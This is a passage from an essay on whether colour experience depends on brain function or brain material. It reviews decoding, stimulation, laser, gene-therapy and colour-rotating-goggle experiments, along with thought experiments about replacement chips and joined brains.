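| A device crosses the signals for red and green on their way to the brain | Strawberries look green | Strawberries look green |
| The person keeps the device and relearns completely how to use colours | Strawberries may look red again | Strawberries still look green |
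| Chips that respond in the same way replace the cells | Strawberries look red | Strawberries look some other colour, or no colour |

Only relearning and replacement experiments can distinguish binding to function from binding to material. Most experiments so far have used electrical currents or unusual signals instead. These can't settle that question, but they can refute particular proposals about what C is and where it is.

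### Reading colours from other people's brains

A program called a decoder can work out from a brain scan which colour someone is looking at. Researchers used to train a decoder on one person's responses and test it on more responses from the same person. Allsop objects that fitting a separate decoder to each brain hides any difference in quality. Suppose that Greta's brain responds to tomatoes exactly as Ruth's responds to lettuce. A decoder fitted to Greta will learn to label that response "red" and will be right every time. A decoder fitted to Ruth would label Greta's response to tomatoes "green", which would reveal that the two brains differ.

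Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture*, come close to the experiment that Allsop wants:

1. Fifteen adults with ordinary colour vision lay in a scanner while a black-and-white checkerboard pattern moved across their visual field. This charted which parts of each brain respond to which places.
2. A program used the charts to translate patterns of activity in one brain into the corresponding patterns in another. It had no information about colour.
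3. The same people looked at expanding rings that were red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness.
4. A decoder learned from everyone's colour responses except one person's, and then had to identify what that person was seeing.

The decoder did better than chance in early visual areas and in some later ones. If brain responses to red and green were often swapped between people, a decoder trained on other people would make systematic mistakes, so the result is some evidence that this kind of physical difference isn't common. The study had only fifteen participants, so it can't rule out rare cases like Greta's, and its rings didn't include blue. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* also mentions that this type of scan averages activity over millimetres of tissue, which may miss how individual neurons respond to colour.

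The decoder's success also calls for caution because part of it came from the way colour responses vary across the map of the visual field. In one area, parts that represent the centre of gaze responded more to yellow, and parts that represent the periphery responded more to red. A decoder can use this difference to tell the colours apart even if the difference has nothing to do with how yellow looks.

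The labels "red", "green" and "yellow" also came from the rings, not from the participants' experiences. If the same brain state came with redness in one person and greenness in another, the decoder would work just as well. Bannert accepts this in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, saying that the study compares brain responses and that people's experiences of colour might still differ drastically. Someone proposing a binding assumes that people in the same brain state have the same colour experience, which the study can't test.

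Successful decoding doesn't identify C either. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, note that researchers can decode colours from both V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later one. In V4, but not V1, the similarities between activity patterns follow the similarities people see between colours, which makes V4 a better candidate for part of the basis of colour experience. In monkeys shown a different face to each eye, researchers could decode both the face the animal was seeing and the one it had stopped seeing. So a brain area can carry information about something the animal isn't currently experiencing.

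### Colours produced by a current

Researchers can pass a current into a brain area to test whether activity there is enough to make a person see a colour when nothing coloured is in view. In 2008 Dona Murphey, Daniel Yoshor and Michael Beauchamp described a patient with an electrode implanted over a colour-selective area on the underside of the brain. The electrode recorded the strongest response when the patient looked at blue-purple. When the researchers passed a current through it, the patient reported seeing blue-purple.

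This is a small test of the right form, since the measurements predicted the colour before the current produced it. It also separates the experience from the light. However, it involved one patient and one electrode, and the current affected many cells, which would in turn have affected others. The experience may therefore have depended on activity elsewhere.

In a later case, researchers stimulated several places along the same part of another patient's brain. At places that responded more strongly to colour than to grey, the patient saw rainbows on top of whatever object was in view, and the object didn't change. One might expect a rainbow if the current activated cells for many colours at once, but someone proposing a binding would want to predict the rainbow, not just explain it afterwards.

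Researchers can produce colours by stimulating only some parts of the brain. *Electrical Stimulation of Visual Cortex* (Bosking, Beauchamp and Yoshor, 2017) reports that a current in the early visual areas readily produces spots of light, called phosphenes, but a current in later areas alone usually produces nothing the person can see. When stimulating later areas does produce an experience, some patients report faces or remembered scenes and others only spots of light or colour, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*. Phosphenes from early areas may be black, white or coloured. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* reports that a stronger current can turn a coloured phosphene yellowish or white, perhaps because the current spreads to cells for other colours.

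People with damage to the colour-selective areas sometimes say that everything looks grey or washed out, which supports the same general location. Some can still tell objects apart by colour alone, and this remaining ability is a problem for anyone who identifies C with the ability to discriminate colours. A functionalist who includes more effects in the role can reply that these patients have lost other parts of it, such as the ability to say which colour a thing is.

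### Signals that eyes don't normally send

The medium-wave cones respond to light that also affects the long-wave cones, the short-wave cones or both, so no natural light activates medium-wave cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to do it with a laser. They first mapped the type of each cone in a small patch of a person's retina. Then they tracked the movements of the eye and aimed tiny doses of green laser light at the medium-wave cones one by one. If we write the activity of the long-, medium- and short-wave cones in that order, the aim was

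$$(L, M, S) = (0, 1, 0)$$

which is why the team named the resulting colour "olo".

Five people saw olo, including three who co-wrote the paper. They described a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. They had to add white light to olo before it matched the most similar single-wavelength light. When the researchers deliberately misdirected the laser so that the same light fell on cones of every type, people saw the laser's ordinary green. The colour therefore depended on which cones the light reached, not on its wavelength. Some light still leaks onto neighbouring cones, so nobody has yet seen the effect of stimulating only medium-wave cones.

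Olo is close to what a binding needs, because colour scientists predicted an unfamiliar experience from a description of what the cones would be doing. But they predicted only its position in the quality space, further from grey than any natural blue-green. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is a very saturated green, not a new colour. If he is right, the experiment extends a familiar region of the quality space and doesn't require a new quality. Whether or not he is right, someone like Mary could have worked out from the cone values which colours olo resembles, but not how it looks.

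Researchers can also use lasers to test where the visual system determines a colour. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, aimed light at single cones and asked people what colour the spot was. The type of cone predicted the answer on average, but two cones of the same type could produce clearly different colours. This would be hard to explain if redness belonged to the chemistry of one type of cone. It makes more sense if the colour depends on what later cells do with a cone's signal. The result counts against the simplest version of a view like Jones's, which attributes qualities to detector cells, but not against a version that places those cells further along the visual pathway.

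Adding a pigment changes the signals for longer. All male squirrel monkeys are red–green colour-blind because they lack one of the pigments that humans have. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the human gene for the long-wave pigment into the retinas of two adult males. The monkeys had to find and touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. Before treatment, they couldn't find patches of certain blue-greens and red-violets. About five months afterwards they could, and they kept the ability for more than two years.

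Many scientists had expected an adult brain to be unable to use a kind of signal it had never received. The team suggested that existing circuits, which compared short-wave cones with the rest, could also carry the new difference. To pass the test, the monkeys only had to find patches that looked different from grey. They may have seen red for the first time, but they would also have passed if the patches had looked different in some way that humans never experience.

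People can describe changes in what they see. In 2023 Ayelet McKyton and colleagues described four patients with an inherited form of achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones don't work and people see in shades of grey. After gene therapy in one eye, the patients noticed that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different, and they could detect some coloured patches only with the treated eye. But they still failed the standard clinical tests for colour vision, and when they searched for a coloured item among others, they didn't notice it immediately.

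None of the patients suddenly saw the colours that other people see. So if the treated cones worked properly, cone activity isn't enough for ordinary redness, and the brain must also have developed suitable circuits. But the treatment may have restored only weak signals, in which case the patients' brains never received the input they needed. The monkeys had an easier task because they already had two working types of cone and circuits for comparing their signals, whereas the patients had relied all their lives on rods, the cells people use in dim light.

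### Colour-rotating goggles

Gene therapy adds signals without changing what the old ones mean, whereas goggles can change which things produce which signals while leaving the eye and brain alone. In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015) fitted two people with goggles that showed them video from a camera with every hue rotated by 120 degrees. Red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. One person wore the goggles for part of each day and the other continuously for nearly a week.

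This resembles the beginning of Block's story about Inverted Earth, in which a traveller wears colour-inverting lenses for years. The question is whether tomatoes still look blue once the wearer has learned to treat that appearance as a sign of ripeness. Some philosophers who explain experience by a person's skills in dealing with the world would expect tomatoes to look red again eventually.

Neither person showed any sign that the colours themselves were returning to normal. Both did adapt in one respect, colour constancy, which is the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour as the lighting changes. The goggles disrupted it at first, because the camera rotated the colour of the light along with everything else, but it later recovered. When people wear tinted glasses, by contrast, the tint fades and the world regains its usual look, as *Visual mode switching learned through repeated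 adaptation to color* describes. The visual system can correct for a tint by changing how strongly it responds to each kind of cone, but it can't undo a rotation so simply.

The blue tomatoes don't refute functionalism, because a few days of practice didn't replace the associations of a lifetime. The wearers still remembered what tomatoes used to look like, and they knew the word "blue" and what the goggles did. A quality-space theorist wouldn't expect practice to change the look anyway, since turning every hue by the same amount preserves the order of the hues, and the state that tomatoes now cause is still between the states for green and purple. The result counts mainly against theories that identify redness with the way a person currently uses a colour. It is also what we'd expect if redness goes with particular brain cells, because tomatoes were activating cells that usually respond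 to blue.

If a wearer did say after ten years that tomatoes looked red again, that would also be hard to interpret. The experience might have changed back, or the wearer might have forgotten what redness was like and begun to use the word "red" for blueness. Dennett's surgeon raises the same difficulty, because altering either the colour signals or the memories could produce the same surprise. Longer and larger studies would still help. In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, a 2025 conference abstract about two further experiments, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether the visual system adapts to rotated hues at all.

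### Changing the colours that aren't in view

Theories that define redness by its relations to other colours have to say which relations count. Fleming and Shea distinguish two answers. On the "instantiated relations" view, people experience only the relations between things they are actually experiencing, such as a strawberry and its leaves. The other colours they could have seen make no difference. Similarly, the mercury level in a thermometer indicates one temperature, and the unused part of the scale contributes nothing to the reading.

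On the "whole-structure" view, every possible colour affects how the one a person is seeing looks. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. Changing the map changes what the dot means, even if the dot doesn't move. If this view is right, someone who could only ever see one kind of flash would not experience it as having any particular colour.

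The two views predict different results from an experiment like this:

1. Record the pattern of activity in a colour area while the subject looks at something red.
2. Disable the neurons that the brain uses only for some distant colour, such as blue.
3. Produce the original pattern for red again, for example with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light.

Suppose an experimenter disables a person's neurons for blue and shows them red again, with the neurons for red responding exactly as they did the first time. Red should look the same as before if only instantiated relations matter, and different if the whole structure matters. The responses to red have to stay the same because disabling the neurons for blue might also disturb them, and then red would look different on either view. Fleming and Shea compare this disturbance to cutting a hole in a stretched rubber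 sheet, which shifts the remaining points. A real test has to be like cutting a hole in a sheet of paper, where the other points stay in place.

They also connect these views with theories of what makes a state conscious. On some theories, the colour is located in the visual areas, and frontal areas, if they matter at all, only control whether it becomes conscious. These theories are compatible with either view. On other theories, the frontal areas must represent the content of an experience again. If the whole structure mattered, the frontal areas would have to copy all of it, and it isn't clear that they do. On these theories, changing the similarities in visual areas would change experience only if the change carried over to the frontal copy, though it might still affect behaviour without doing so.

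The nearest result that Fleming and Shea mention concerns space, not colour. Song and colleagues trained people to try to strengthen the connections between two places in the visual map. Afterwards, the apparent distance between other, untrained places had changed too. This suggests that a local change can alter experienced relations elsewhere, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody restored the original patterns of activity. No one seems to have run the three-step experiment with colour since 2024.

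The methods are much easier to use in animals, but animals can't describe a change in how red looks. Fleming and Shea suggest starting with behavioural tests of which stimuli an animal treats as similar. Those tests would be useful, but they expose a problem with the experiment. If the recreated pattern for red sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as before, the subject will behave the same way and say the same things, whichever view is right. If the subject behaves differently, some signal must have changed, and a defender of instantiated relations can say that the signal explains the difference.

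### What reports leave undecided

In living brains, function and material nearly always change together. A current that activates the cells for blue-purple activates cells with a certain chemistry as well as certain connections. A week in goggles changes what a signal leads to by physically altering connections between neurons. Someone who binds redness to a computation and someone who binds it to neural tissue can therefore both accept almost every result described so far.

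It might help to find two people whose brains carry out the same colour processing with different chemicals. Both would use "red" for the same things and make the same comparisons, so their reports would match, and a matching report is just what both theories predict. The point is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that redness goes with function, $M$ the hypothesis that it goes with material, and $E$ the reports:

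$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid M)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(M)}$$

If the two people are exact functional duplicates, their reports are equally likely on both hypotheses, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who thought $F$ three times as likely as $M$ before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

Researchers can sometimes do without reports during an experiment, for instance by recording from the brain while a monkey or a person just watches. This helps to separate activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with preparing an answer. But they know which recordings go with seeing red only because people have told them at some stage. Eye movements and pupil size have the same limitation, and they are functional too.

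Experiments can still rule out specific proposals, because both sides trust the reports of ordinary people in ordinary conditions. If someone truthfully reported redness while a certain area was inactive, activity in that area couldn't be part of C. We can use reports to narrow down where C is and which differences between colours it has to capture, but not to determine whether something with the same organisation made of different material would have the same experience.

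### Artificial parts and joined brains

Blind people with retinal implants already have an artificial part in the process that leads to seeing colour. Most of them have lost their rods and cones to disease, and the implant stimulates the remaining cells in the retina. *Color and cellular selectivity of retinal ganglion cell subtypes* discusses seven users of the Argus II implant who had been blind for decades. When researchers raised the frequency of the implant's pulses but kept the brightness the same, five of the seven reported that the spots of light became bluer. One saw mainly yellow and white at 6 pulses a second and mainly blue at 120. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* describes another trial, in which nine patients reported eight colours between them, including pink but not red.

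So a person doesn't need working cones at the time to experience a colour. Few philosophers doubted this, since people dream in colour. To separate function from material, someone would have to replace cells much further along, in the part of the brain where C is supposed to be.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test in which surgeons would replace part of a person's brain that matters for conscious experience with a chip, then ask whether anything was missing. If the chip did everything the cells had done, the person would say "no" whether or not the experience had changed, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons. If the person said that colours had gone, the chip must have been sending different signals from the cells, and a functionalist would look for the function it lacked. The test would indicate whether a particular chip can support normal reports,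 but inferring redness from those reports requires assuming that they are accurate, which Block and Schwitzgebel dispute.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe suggests replacing half of the visual brain with a device and connecting it to the living half. Each half of the brain normally handles one side of the visual field. If the person saw both sides as a single scene, Watanabe would take that as evidence that the device had experiences too. One advantage of this test is that the living half does the reporting. But the device might only send information that the living half uses to build the whole scene, much as an implant sends information to the brain without being conscious. Watanabe needs to assume that the connection carries too little information for that, or rule it out in some other way.

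Allsop has three tests, which rely on progressively fewer assumptions. The weakest uses a completed list of which brain states go with which qualities. If your brain state when you see a strawberry were the same as mine when I see grass, I could infer from the list that your redness is like my greenness. Allsop admits that this assumes the same material, behaving in the same way, has the same quality in everyone, which is part of the proposed binding itself. In a stronger test, scientists find something with a quality that nobody has experienced, called "grue", and add it to a person's brain so that they find out what grue is like. This removes the need to compare people. But if the new material changes how the brain works, that change in function might produce the new experience.

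For the strongest test, Allsop imagines joining two people's brains with a cable, as the corpus callosum joins the two halves of one brain. Ruth would see her own view and Greta's together, and if a tomato looked green to Greta, Ruth would know it directly. Allsop thinks Ruth couldn't be mistaken. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are a slightly similar natural case. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family says each can sometimes see what is in front of the other. But most of the evidence comes from informal tests, and the twins' brains developed together.

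Engineers would have to decide how a cable should connect Ruth's and Greta's brains. Suppose Greta's brain responds to tomatoes with pattern 2, which Ruth's brain produces for lettuce. If the cable passes on pattern 2 unchanged, Ruth will probably say Greta's tomato looks green. If the cable translates pattern 2 into Ruth's pattern for tomatoes, she'll say it looks red. The engineers could adjust the cable until the women agreed about tomatoes, but that would correct for the difference between their brains, just as a decoder fitted to each person does.

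Allsop would presumably insist on a cable that joins the experiences themselves without translating anything. We would then learn more from Ruth's answer than from any ordinary report. But a functionalist could still explain her answer without supposing that Greta ever experienced greenness. On this account, pattern 2 has the role of redness in Greta's brain, where it makes her call things "red" and group them with oranges. Once the cable delivers it to Ruth's brain, it has the role of greenness, so it looks green to her. To rule this out, Allsop has to assume that a state keeps its quality when it becomes part of a different brain, which people who bind redness to a role deny.
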